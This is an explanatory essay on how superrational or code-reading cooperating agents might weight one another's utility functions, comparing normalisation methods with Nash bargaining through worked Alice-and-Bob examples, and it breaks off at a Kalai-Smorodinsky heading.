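# How superrational agents should weight one another's utility functions, and whether the weights should change as they learn

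## Why cooperating agents need a shared set of weights

Agents with different goals can often all do better by cooperating, even when no contract or court binds them. Decision theorists have studied two such settings. In one, the agents reason so much alike that each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. In the other, the agents act through computer programs that can read one another's source code. In both settings, agents that have decided to cooperate must still settle whose goals count and how much.

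The usual answer is for all the agents to maximize one weighted sum of their utility functions. An agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. The agents multiply each function by a non-negative weight and add the results to get their compromise utility function. Decision theory, bargaining theory and welfare economics all bear on where the weights come from and whether they should change as the agents learn more about the world.

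### Cooperation without a contract

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard test case, two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), mutual cooperation pays $3 each and mutual defection $1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason that way end up with $1 each when they could have had $3.

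The argument for defecting looks much weaker when the other player is a copy of you. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) uses a game with twenty participants, each of whom can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Suppose the other nineteen are exact copies of you, deciding deterministically in identical circumstances. For any fixed choices by the others, defecting would still pay you more. But it is impossible for you to defect while they cooperate, so your only possible payoffs are $38 and $5.

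A superrational agent assumes that agents who reason as it does will reach the same choice, so it picks the choice that is best when all of them make it. Hofstadter, who coined the term superrationality, was thinking of similar reasoners rather than copies. He compared them to two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the United States who each divide 507 by 13 and get 39 without communicating. His definition also requires superrational thinkers to take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers.

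Hofstadter had twenty friends each play one move against the other nineteen. Universal cooperation would have paid each of them $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep looking for a reason to cooperate but found none, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does".

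Nagel's premise is correct, but whether it settles the matter depends on one's decision theory. As Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) explain in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and so favours defecting even against a copy, while evidential decision theory ranks acts by what the agent should expect given that it performs them, and so favours cooperating. Philosophers have disagreed about this since 1969. Even for those who accept superrationality, the argument works only if the agent has no better evidence than its own choice about what the others will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction who tells each player, just before the reply is sent, that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player's own choice is then almost no further evidence about theirs, so the argument for cooperating fails.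 All the players hear similar predictions and end up worse off than if they had heard none.

Programs that read one another can cooperate without settling this dispute. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program that can treat the other programs both as instructions and as text to compare. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player could raise its expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. His one-line program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the opponent's program defects and the player who deviated gets at most $1. The game is played once, with no threat of later punishment, and neither player has to treat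 a choice as evidence of anything.

The equilibrium is fragile, though, because both players must submit exactly the same program, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, tracing the idea back to work by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s. This is difficult for two organisations whose software differs for ordinary reasons. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria very brittle and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts. One such program cooperates with a small probability without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. That small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other for ever.

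In the prisoner's dilemma, the players are in the same position, so they don't need to work out what terms would be fair. Most problems lack this symmetry. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend on Alice's goals or on Bob's. Every unit spent on Alice's goals adds 1 to her utility, whoever spends it. Bob's goals have diminishing returns. A person who spends *s* units on them adds √(2*s*) to his utility, so adding 1 takes half a unit, adding 2 takes two units, and adding 3 takes four and a half. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16.

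Alice and Bob would both do better under either of two arrangements than by going it alone. If each spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4. If each spends 1.5 units on Bob's goals instead, Alice gets 12 and Bob gets about 3.46. Alice prefers the second arrangement and Bob prefers the first. They can't work out which to adopt just from knowing that they reason alike. Reading each other's code doesn't settle it either, because Tennenholtz also proves that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each player at least what the others cannot take from it, which usually allows a wide range of outcomes.

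### Why equal weight needs a scale

An obvious proposal is to count everyone equally, which here means maximising the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. With the current numbers, the sum is highest when each spends half a unit on Bob's goals, which gives Alice 14 and Bob 2. Bob had 3.16 without cooperation, so equal counting leaves him more than a third worse off.

A utility function records an agent's preferences, including preferences between gambles, but many different functions record the same ones. The philosopher Greaves gives the standard result in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*: if *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Preferences therefore leave open both the size of the unit and the position of zero, much as a temperature can be written in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose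 someone writes Bob's utility in units half as large, so that all his numbers double. Bob still makes the same choices, but the sum of the two functions is now highest when each person spends 2 units on Bob's goals. The "equal" compromise then gives Alice 11 and Bob 4, in the old units. Bob now gains from the arrangement instead of losing by it, only because the notation changed.

Moving the zero point of an agent's utility function adds the same constant to the total for every outcome, so the same outcome still ranks highest. Changing the unit can change which outcome ranks highest. Harsanyi (2008) notes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that different people's utilities must be in the same units before they can be added, but need not start from comparable zeros.

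The size of a difference within one person's utility function is meaningful, and Harsanyi shows how to infer it from behaviour. If going from *A* to *A′* is a bigger gain for Bob than going from *B* to *B′*, then Bob prefers an even chance of *A′* or *B* to an even chance of *B′* or *A*. But Bob's choices reveal only his own preferences, so we can't use them to compare his gains with Alice's. “Count everyone equally” therefore has no meaning until someone picks a scale. Picking a scale is the same as picking weights, because doubling Bob's utilities before adding everyone's together gives the same ranking as leaving them alone and giving him a weight of 2. Oesterheld describes the appeal to a common unit as passing the buck, which seems right.

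Harsanyi thought that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's ordinary pleasures and calamities. He argued that people differ for reasons that psychology could in principle describe, and that our guesses about each other, though often wrong, are meaningful. He conceded that the guesses get worse as the other person's background gets more remote. Oesterheld and Treutlein consider cooperation between agents in parts of the universe that can never interact, and these agents' goals may have nothing to do with pleasure or calamity. A shared human sense of what a concert ticket is worth to a friend is not much help to them.

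### One sum for everybody

It may seem arbitrary to look for a weighted sum in the first place, when one could multiply utilities or attend only to the worst-off party. The main reason for adding is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and in Greaves's statement it has three conditions:

- The compromise ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
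- Each party's own ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
- If every party finds one lottery at least as good as another, the compromise ranking puts it at least as high, and strictly higher if some party strictly prefers it.

It follows that the compromise ranking is the ranking by a sum of the parties' utilities, provided that one chooses a suitable unit for each party. With the units held fixed instead, the result is a weighted sum:

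*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ

The proof uses the third condition, which implies that two lotteries must rank equally if they give every party the same expected utility. The compromise value of a lottery can therefore depend only on each party's expected utility. An even mixture of two lotteries gives each party an expected utility halfway between what the two lotteries give. Because the compromise ranking also obeys expected utility theory, the mixture's compromise value must be halfway between those of the two lotteries. A function that respects mixtures in this way is linear, up to a constant, so the compromise value can't be the product of the parties' utilities or the utility of the worst-off party.

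The third condition is a version of the Pareto principle. A related term is "Pareto-optimal", which describes an outcome where no party can be made better off without making another worse off. Alice and Bob's starting point of 10 and 3.16 is not Pareto-optimal, because they could get 11 and 4 instead.

Agents looking for a compromise only need the utility functions in Harsanyi's theorem to represent what each party prefers, so they can ignore the philosophical debate over whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, given that its utilities might not measure well-being. Two other features of the theorem matter more to them. First, all parties evaluate the same lotteries with the same probabilities, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover agents with different priors (the probabilities a party assigns to possible worlds before making the observations in question). Greaves notes that some economists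 reject the Pareto condition for lotteries for a related reason, which is that a person's tastes may deserve deference when their factual beliefs do not. Second, the theorem barely constrains the weights. Oesterheld and Treutlein use a weaker Pareto condition that omits the strict part, and Oesterheld remarks that under it an agent could satisfy the theorem by giving all the weight to itself.

So each cooperator should maximise some weighted sum, but Alice and Bob could still use different weights, each conceding something while favouring their own side. Oesterheld argued against favouring one's own side. Suppose that two agents in symmetrical positions each face a choice at some point between a gain of *x* for themselves and a slightly larger gain, *x* + ε, for the other. Both do better if both always choose the larger gain, but agents who weight themselves more heavily will pass it up whenever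 ε is small enough. They would then still be maximising different functions, and could trade again until they were maximising the same one. Oesterheld was only moderately confident that this holds in general, and said he had no formal proof.

Treutlein's Theorem 6 covers an important class of cases, those with additive separability, where each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent's actions. Every agent chooses the action that maximises its own weighted sum of the parties' utilities. If all agents use the same weights, and all the weights are positive, the joint result is Pareto-optimal. Multiplying all of an agent's weights by the same positive number doesn't change its choice, so only the ratios between weights matter. If two agents' weights differ in their ratios and the boundary of what each agent can achieve is smooth, the joint result is not Pareto-optimal,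 meaning that some party could have had more without any other party getting less.

If cooperating agents weight the parties' utilities differently, they can change their choices in a way that benefits every party. Suppose two agents can each help two parties, A and B, and at the best points open to each agent, doing more for B means doing less for A. An agent that counts A's utility twice as heavily as B's will shift effort towards B until giving up another unit of A's utility would produce only 2 units for B. An agent that counts A's utility three times as heavily will stop when the rate is 3. If the second agent then gives up one more small unit of A's utility, it produces 3 for B. If the first agent gives up 2.5 of B's utility, it produces 1.25 for A. Together, these changes give A a net gain of 0.25 and B a net gain of 0.5. Such a swap exists whenever the two rates differ, so the agents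 run out of swaps only when their weights are in the same ratio. This is the economic rule that marginal rates of substitution must be equal.

Both agents in that example favoured A. The waste comes from the difference between their weights, whoever the weights favour.

Suppose Alice's utility has a weight of 1 and Bob's has a weight of *w*. An agent using those weights will spend *w*²/2 units on Bob's goals, which adds *w* to his utility. The table shows the results for four pairs of weights.

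| Weight on Bob's utility in Alice's sum | Weight on Bob's utility in Bob's sum | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only his own utility counts | 10 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 2 |

When Alice uses 1 and Bob uses 3, each leaning towards their own goals, Bob ends up better off than he started, but Alice gains nothing. If both use 2, Bob does just as well and Alice gets one unit more. A shared weight of 1, shown in the last row, is also Pareto-optimal, but it leaves Bob worse off than he started. Theorem 6 implies that the cooperators should share their weights, but it doesn't determine which weights, because every positive shared weight they can act on gives a Pareto-optimal result. Only shared weights between about 1.58 and 2.24 leave both better off than they started.

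Treutlein acknowledges that the theorem has limits. Separability suits agents who cannot affect one another and who care about the total of some good across the universe. It fails for someone who cares about average welfare, because the value of what happens in one place then depends on what happens elsewhere. Smoothness can fail when an agent has only a few distinct options, because the boundary of what it can achieve then has corners. At a corner, a range of weights selects the same option, so it may be enough for the agents' weights to be close. When programs can read each other, their players usually do affect one another, but the programs can fix a whole joint plan. If they can also randomise jointly, any Pareto-optimal plan maximises a single weighted sum of the players' utilities, even if nobody chose the weights.

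### What might stay fixed

Now suppose a fair coin will decide which of Alice and Bob gets the 10 units and which gets the 5, and they settle their terms before it lands. Without cooperation, Alice's expected utility is 7.5 and Bob's is about 3.82. With a shared weight of 2.5 on Bob's utility, each spends 3.125 units on Bob's goals however the coin lands. This gives Alice a utility of 8.75 and Bob 5, so both have good reason to agree.

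The coin lands, and Alice has the 10 units. She could keep all 10 on her own, but the agreement gives her 8.75. Only the weights found earlier, between 1.58 and 2.24, would now benefit both of them, and 2.5 is outside that range. Should the weight stay at 2.5?

At least three things might stay fixed after the agents learn something. The first is the policy, a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. Here the policy is to spend 3.125 units on Bob's goals whichever way the coin lands. The second is the set of weights on the parties' utility functions, here 1 and 2.5. The third is the set of weights on possible worlds, which are the probabilities an agent uses to calculate expected utility. These were one half each before the coin landed, and for an agent that updates in the ordinary way they are now one and zero.

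In the coin case, Alice can update completely, ruling out the world in which Bob got the 10 units, and still carry out the original policy, as long as she keeps the weight of 2.5. What she spends in this world has no effect in the other, so she can leave the other world out of her calculation and get the same answer. Updating changes her weights on worlds but not her policy or her weights on utility functions. If she and Bob renegotiated, the weight on Bob's utility would fall, and so the policy would change.

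If Alice and Bob had disagreed beforehand about the odds of the coin, the best policy for them to fix in advance would generally have them act afterwards as though the weights on their utility functions had shifted, even though they hadn't renegotiated them. If one of them also cares about what happens in worlds other than the actual one, it matters a great deal whether an agent keeps giving weight to a world it has ruled out, even if they haven't yet chosen a policy and the weights on their utility functions stay the same.

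People who dispute whether “the weights” should change often confuse these three. They treat an argument for keeping a policy as an argument for keeping the weights on utility functions, or an argument for ordinary updating as an argument for renegotiation. The distinction is easy to miss in Treutlein's model, which treats cooperation as a single decision. That decision could be a commitment to a policy or a commitment to maximise a compromise utility function in future. Treutlein doesn't need to choose between them because he assumes that nothing the agents learn later will reopen the decision, but agents who do learn something relevant have to choose.

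Five views on where the weights come from, and on what becomes of them after learning, have some following:

- Weights come from putting all the utility functions on one scale, for instance by giving each the same range or the same variance, and then adding them.
- Weights come from a bargain: the parties identify the outcome that a reasonable bargain would reach, given what each would get without one, and use whatever weights make that outcome the best.
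- The parties should set their weights as if no one knew which world is actual, and keep to them afterwards.
- A party's weight should rise or fall with the probability that its prior gave to what the agents then observe, a pattern that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell derive in a theorem about parties with different priors.
- Every party is owed what it would get after updating on what it has learned, whatever looked best beforehand.

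## The view that weights come from putting utility functions on one scale

If "count everyone equally" has no meaning until someone picks a scale, one natural response is to pick the scale by a rule that treats every party's utility function alike, which is usually called normalisation. It suits agents who can't communicate, because each can apply the rule alone.

### Oesterheld's impartial sum

Oesterheld begins with a case so symmetrical that the agents don't need to negotiate. Each agent in a group chooses between producing *b* units of utility for its own goals and producing *c* units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the group. Their choices are perfectly correlated. If they all help, each agent is picked *k* times on average and can expect to receive *kc* units, so they should help whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. When they help, they give their own goals no priority, even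 though each agent helps only to further its own goals.

For less symmetrical cases, he proposes weighting the shared sum impartially. Impartial weights need not lead to equal effort for everyone, because an agent that knows little about what a distant party values can do little for it, whatever that party's weight.

Oesterheld's test of impartiality is that everyone should gain equally from the compromise. In the simplest version, party *i*'s gain is

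*G*ᵢ = E[*u*ᵢ | everyone maximises *u*\*] − E[*u*ᵢ | no compromise]

where E stands for expected value and *u*\* is the compromise utility function. Take Alice and Bob, who get 10 and 3.16 without a compromise. If they both put a weight of 2.03 on Bob's utility, each gains 0.89.

Someone still has to decide that a gain of 0.89 for Alice equals a gain of 0.89 for Bob. But as Oesterheld points out, a mistake about units does less harm here than in a plain sum. Suppose Bob's units are halved, so that all his numbers double. The weight that equalises the gains is then 1.91 on his old scale, and in the old units Alice gains 1.33 and Bob 0.67. The choice of units changes how they divide the gains, but both still gain.

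Equal gains may be the wrong target when some value systems have more holders or more resources. If an agent's utility function already counts in the compromise because someone else with the same function has joined, the agent may get nothing extra by joining too. Oesterheld therefore wanted each value system's gains to be proportional to the resources its holders contribute. One could divide each party's gain by a measure of its contribution, such as the Shapley value, which averages what a party adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. Similarly, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes the ideal compromise utility function as one that reflects the distribution of values among all cooperators. Neither source gives a formula for turning headcount and resources into weights.

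Suitable weights may also not exist. Oesterheld imagines three players sharing strawberry and vanilla cake, each of whom gets the same satisfaction from every extra slice of a given flavour. Some swaps would make all three better off. But a weighted sum is highest when all the strawberry goes to whoever has the highest weighted utility per slice of it, and likewise for the vanilla. With only two flavours, someone gets no cake unless the weights produce an exact tie, in which case the sum doesn't determine who gets what.

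Oesterheld didn't commit to a particular way of setting the weights. He rejected the most common normalisation method, which uses each utility function's range, and thought using the variance was a promising line of research.

### Normalising by range

Range normalisation sets each party's best option at 1 and its worst at 0:

*û*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − min *u*) / (max *u* − min *u*)

The method needs a list of the options, but no probabilities. It doesn't work for a function that has no upper or lower limit.

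Alice's utility runs from 0, when both spend everything on Bob's goals, to 15. Bob's runs from 0 to 7.63. Dividing each function by its range gives Bob's utility 15/7.63, or about 1.96, times the weight of Alice's. With these weights, Alice gets 11.14 and Bob gets 3.93, so both do better than they would alone.

Now suppose that Bob has the 10 units and Alice the 5. The ranges and therefore the weight are unchanged, so the outcome is again 11.14 for Alice and 3.93 for Bob. Bob does worse than the 4.47 he would have had alone, because range normalisation ignores who owns the resources. Oesterheld makes this objection with the example of a millionaire and a beggar. If their preferences count equally, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

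The result can also depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose Alice and Bob have their original holdings, but Alice could also wreck something Bob treasures, which would bring his utility down to −10 and hers to 0. Bob's range grows to 17.63, and the weight on his utility falls to 0.85. He ends up with 1.70, about half of what he would have had alone.

Even agents with equal resources may have reason to refuse range normalisation. Oesterheld describes one agent who cares overwhelmingly about a rarely attainable state of the world, and another who divides all states into good and bad. When both utility functions are scaled from 0 to 1, ordinary decisions affect the first agent's utility much less than the second's, so the second nearly always gets its way. An agent who accepts range normalisation because it stands to benefit also gets little evidence that the agents who stand to lose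 will accept it, which removes much of a superrational agent's reason for accepting.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) raise a similar objection. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, though they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. Their example is Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, a conclusion they find incredible.

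### Normalising by variance

Variance normalisation equalises how widely utilities are spread over all the options, so extreme options matter less:

*û*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*, where *μ* = Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) and *σ*² = Σ *p*(*x*)(*u*(*x*) − *μ*)²

Here *p* is a probability distribution over options, and *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the party's utility. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely options. One party gives fifty of them a utility of 1 and fifty a utility of 0, so its *σ* is 0.5. Another gives one option a utility of 1, one a utility of 0, and the other ninety-eight utilities very close to 0.5, so its *σ* is about 0.07. Both have the same range, but variance normalisation gives the second party's utility differences about seven times as much weight. This partly answers Oesterheld's complaint about rarely attainable states.

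The drawback is that someone has to specify *p*, and different choices can give different weights even when the utility functions and resources stay the same. If every way for Alice and Bob to split their resources is equally likely, the variance of Alice's utility is 6.25 times that of Bob's, and the weight on Bob's utility is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5. Alice then gets 8.75, less than the 10 she had alone. If *p* instead covers only the extreme choices, in which each spends everything on one person's goals, the weight is 2.04. Alice then gets 10.83 and Bob 4.08, so both gain.

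MacAskill and colleagues propose basing *p* on the agent's prior probabilities of facing various sets of options. They favour broad normalisation, which uses one scale for all the decisions an agent might face, over narrow normalisation, which rescales the functions separately for each decision.

One of their reasons is that narrow normalisation leads to cycles. Suppose three parties have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first ranks *C* over *B* over *A*, the second ranks *A* over *C* over *B*, and the third ranks *B* over *A* over *C*. When only two options are available, narrow normalisation gives every party's preference the same strength, so the side with more weight wins. *B* beats *A* by 0.7 to 0.3, *C* beats *B* by 0.7 to 0.3, and *A* beats *C* by 0.6 to 0.4.

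Narrow normalisation also removes differences in stakes, which often make trade worthwhile. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) gives an example about moral theories that adapts easily to two parties. They face two decisions, in each of which going down is worth 4 to both. Going up is worth 5 to one party and 1 to the other, and they swap places between the decisions. Suppose that in each decision, the party that prefers going up has slightly more than half the weight. Narrow normalisation treats its stake of 1 as equal to the other party's stake of 3, so they go up both times. Each gets a total of 6, when going down twice would have given each of them 8. Gustafsson mainly criticises the policy of following whichever moral theory one finds most probable, but he argues that the problem extends to variance normalisation. In this case, broad normalisation avoids the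 loss because a stake of 3 then counts for more than a stake of 1.

MacAskill and colleagues want *p* to come from the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it starts with before any evidence, so that the scale doesn't shift as the agent learns. If it did shift, an agent might choose one option while knowing that it would later wish it had chosen another. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that people have different priors, but reply that anyone who combines people's preferences already has to assume one fixed set of probabilities. This is a fair defence of variance normalisation against its rivals, but cooperators with different priors still have to agree on which one to use.

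### What equal influence means

MacAskill and colleagues defend variance normalisation by arguing that it gives every party an equal say. They have two arguments for this.

The first is geometrical. If there are *n* options, a utility function is a list of *n* numbers, or a point in *n*-dimensional space. Functions that rank all options equally lie on a diagonal line, and a party with such a function has no influence on a sum. The further a function is from the line, the more influence its owner has. Straight-line distance from the line is proportional to the standard deviation *σ*, so functions at equal distance from it have equal variance. But if distance is measured as the largest difference on any single option, functions at equal distance have equal range instead. MacAskill and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

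Their other argument, from voting theory, seems stronger. If you add a tiny amount of weight for one party to a weighted sum you know almost nothing about, the chance that this reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the difference between that party's utilities for them. If the ranking reverses, the party gains that same difference. Its expected benefit from the pair is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and the sum of these squares over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance of the party's utility function. A tiny addition of weight is thus worth the same to every party exactly when their variances are equal.

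Treutlein describes this result as giving all players an equal chance of changing the chosen option. Strictly, equalising the average absolute difference between pairs of options does that. Variance normalisation instead equalises the chance multiplied by the size of the benefit, which MacAskill and colleagues consider the more natural measure of influence.

The proof assumes a great deal of ignorance:

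- Before the extra weight goes in, no option is more likely than another to come out on top.
- Almost no pattern of valuations in the existing sum is ruled out.
- Whether one option is available tells you nothing about which others are.

Technical conditions also ensure that the probabilities vary smoothly and the averages are finite. Alice and Bob know each other's utility functions, so they are far less ignorant than this. Agents spread across a large universe come closer, though they may still suspect that some goals are much more common than others. A party that shares a popular goal will often get what it wants without having any influence.

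"Equal" is limited here in two further ways. The argument measures each party's benefit in the units that variance normalisation produces, so it shows that the method is consistent with its own scale but gives no independent evidence that a unit for Alice matches a unit for Bob. It also leaves out what the parties would have had without a compromise. A person choosing between moral theories can ignore that, because theories can't refuse a compromise, but it matters for Alice, who can.

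### Treutlein's Example 7

Treutlein made this objection with a small game. Player 1 can help player 2, which lowers player 1's utility by one and raises player 2's by three. Player 2 can harm player 1, which lowers player 2's utility by one and player 1's by three. Without a compromise, neither acts, because acting would lower its own utility whatever the other does, so both get 0.

Treutlein treats the four outcomes as equally likely. Player 1's utilities average −2 and player 2's average 1. The squared distances from the average add up to 10 for each player, so both variances are 2.5 and both standard deviations about 1.58. (Treutlein divides by 10 rather than 1.58, which gives smaller numbers in the same order.)

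| Player 1 | Player 2 | Utilities | Normalised utilities | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't help | does no harm | 0, 0 | 1.26, −0.63 | 0.63 |
| doesn't help | harms | −3, −1 | −0.63, −1.26 | −1.90 |
| helps | does no harm | −1, 3 | 0.63, 1.26 | 1.90 |
| helps | harms | −4, 2 | −1.26, 0.63 | −0.63 |

The sum is highest when player 1 helps and player 2 does no harm. Since the variances are equal, normalising doesn't change the weights, and one unit for player 2 counts as much as one unit for player 1. Player 1 therefore has to give up 1 so that player 2 can have 3. This leaves player 1 with −1, which is worse than refusing to take part.

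Treutlein's conclusion holds, but the example is not quite fair to variance normalisation. Player 1 can't get more than 0 from any outcome, so no compromise would benefit it, and Treutlein's model elsewhere assumes that every player can gain. A defender could say that player 1 should never have been among the cooperators. That objection doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, who can both gain from cooperating, yet variance normalisation still leaves Alice with 8.75 instead of 10 when every split is equally likely.

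### Gains over many decisions

Defenders of normalisation could reply that one game is too small a sample. If the two players expect to play once in each role, each will lose 1 in one game and gain 3 in the other, for a net gain of 2. A broad scale, covering many decisions, is meant for this sort of situation. Oesterheld similarly expects that an agent who loses from the compromise in its own universe may gain in others.

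But more decisions help only if the losses fall on different parties. If Alice has the 10 units every time and all the splits stay equally likely, the weight on Bob's utility is 2.5 however many times they cooperate, and she loses 1.25 each time.

One could also argue that Alice should accept the loss because it comes from following a good general policy. Treutlein accepts that some agents are updateless, meaning that they follow the policy that looked best before they learned their situation. But he argues that even these agents, and agents who know very little, must judge a trade by some prior beliefs, and that they will rationally refuse it unless those beliefs give them a positive expected gain.

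The coin toss that decides who gets the 10 units shows how much this demands. If Alice's prior probability of getting them is *q*, she expects 5 + 5*q* without a compromise. The compromise, again with a weight of 2.5 on Bob's utility, gives her 8.75 either way, so she should agree in advance if *q* is less than 0.75 and refuse if it is more. With a fair coin, an updateless Alice could reasonably accept getting 8.75 instead of 10 when she wins the toss. With *q* at 0.9, she would have expected 9.5 without the compromise, so the deal would have looked bad to her even before the toss.

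But the variance of each person's utility doesn't depend on who holds the 10 units, so the weight is 2.5 for every *q*. Normalising at an earlier state of knowledge doesn't help unless the rule also accounts for what each party expected to have on its own.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes individual normalisations, which rescale each utility function using only that function, from collective ones, which use all the functions together. He reports that he, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord found no individual method that was clearly the best. His examples of collective methods include the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the feasible outcome with the highest product of gains over having no deal. Treutlein prefers this kind of approach, choosing the outcome first and deriving the weights from it.

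## The view that weights come from a bargain

Treutlein argues that cooperators should derive their weights from the outcome of a bargain. If the parties can randomise and the set of utilities they can achieve has a smooth boundary, a Pareto-optimal outcome determines the weights up to a common factor.

The bargain is hypothetical because superrational agents in distant places never exchange offers. Each has to work out alone what terms they would have reached. To do this, they need a rule that picks one outcome, and economists have been proposing such rules since 1950.

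### Nash's solution

A bargaining problem has two ingredients. One is the set of feasible outcomes, each described by the utilities it gives the parties. The other is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no compromise. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational bargainers of equal skill would agree on if each knew the other's preferences. He laid down conditions on the answer, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, restates as four axioms:

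- **Pareto optimality.** The parties don't settle for an outcome if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the rest.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the unit or the zero point of a party's utility function makes no difference to the outcome.
- **Contraction independence.** If some options that the parties didn't choose turn out to be unavailable, they stick with their choice.

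Only one rule satisfies all four. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point,

(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

where *x*ᵢ is party *i*'s utility under the deal and *d*ᵢ its utility without one. Only outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point are eligible.

Nash's proof for two parties also shows where the weights come from. He rescales the utilities so that disagreement gives each party 0 and the outcome with the highest product of gains gives each party 1. No feasible outcome can then give the parties a total of more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such an outcome with (1, 1) would push the product of their expected gains above the maximum of 1. He then enlarges the feasible set to a symmetric one whose edge is the line where the gains total 2. Symmetry and Pareto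 optimality select (1, 1) from the larger set. By contraction independence, (1, 1) is also the solution of the original problem, and scale invariance lets us translate it back into the original units.

In the rescaled units, the solution maximises the plain sum of the two utilities. Rescaling divided each party's utility by its gain, so in the original units each party's weight is one divided by its gain:

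λᵢ ∝ 1 / (*x*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)

The same formula holds for any number of parties. It makes every party's weighted gain equal.

Nash gives an example in which Bill and Jack barter nine goods. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so Jack's utility should have 12/5, or 2.4, times the weight of Bill's. The knife is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack, so Bill should have it, since 6 is more than 2.4 × 2. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so Jack should have it, since 2.4 × 1 is more than 2. Maximizing the weighted sum also gives the other seven goods to the same people as the solution does. Any weight between 2 and 3 would produce the same allocation, because the goods come in whole units and the solution is at a corner of the set of possible outcomes.

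### Alice and Bob's bargain

Without a deal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If each spends *s* units on Bob's goals, Alice gains 5 − 2*s* and Bob gains 2√(2*s*) − √10. Treutlein finds that the product of these gains is highest when *s* is about 1.85. Alice then gets 11.31, a gain of about 1.31, and Bob gets 3.84, a gain of about 0.68.

One divided by 1.31 is 0.76, and one divided by 0.68 is 1.47. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are about 0.34 for Alice and 0.66 for Bob, so Bob's utility gets 1.92 times as much weight as Alice's. Agents who maximise the sum with those weights will each spend 1.85 units on Bob's goals without needing to refer to the bargain again.

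This handles several of the cases that caused trouble for normalisation:

- If someone doubles all of Bob's numbers, his measured gain doubles and his weight halves, so the outcome stays the same.
- If Bob has the 10 units and Alice the 5, the relative weight on his utility rises to 2.72. Alice gets 7.62 instead of 5, and Bob gets 5.43 instead of 4.47. Range normalisation left him worse off than he was alone.
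- If Alice could wreck something Bob treasures, the outcome doesn't change, provided that the disagreement point stays where it was.

Nobody loses by joining, which was Treutlein's complaint about variance normalisation in his game of helping and harming.

Nash's solution equalises gains, as Oesterheld's test of impartiality does, but in units that depend on the outcome. Equal gains in these units therefore do not imply that 0.68 for Bob matters as much as 1.31 for Alice. The weights depend only on what each party could have alone and what they can achieve together.

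That can produce results that look unfair. Kıbrıs describes a country negotiating to join the European Union, where the only issue is the tariff it may keep on imports from the Union. The country wants a high tariff *t* and the Union a low one. If their utilities are *t* and 1 − *t*, Nash's solution is a tariff of one half. If the country is more averse to risk, with a utility of √*t*, the tariff falls to one third. More generally, a bargainer does better as its opponent becomes more averse to risk. This plausibly describes real negotiations, where a nervous party gives way to avoid a breakdown, but it is harder to see why agents looking for fair terms should give less to whoever is more averse to risk.

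### The Kalai-Smorodinsky alternative

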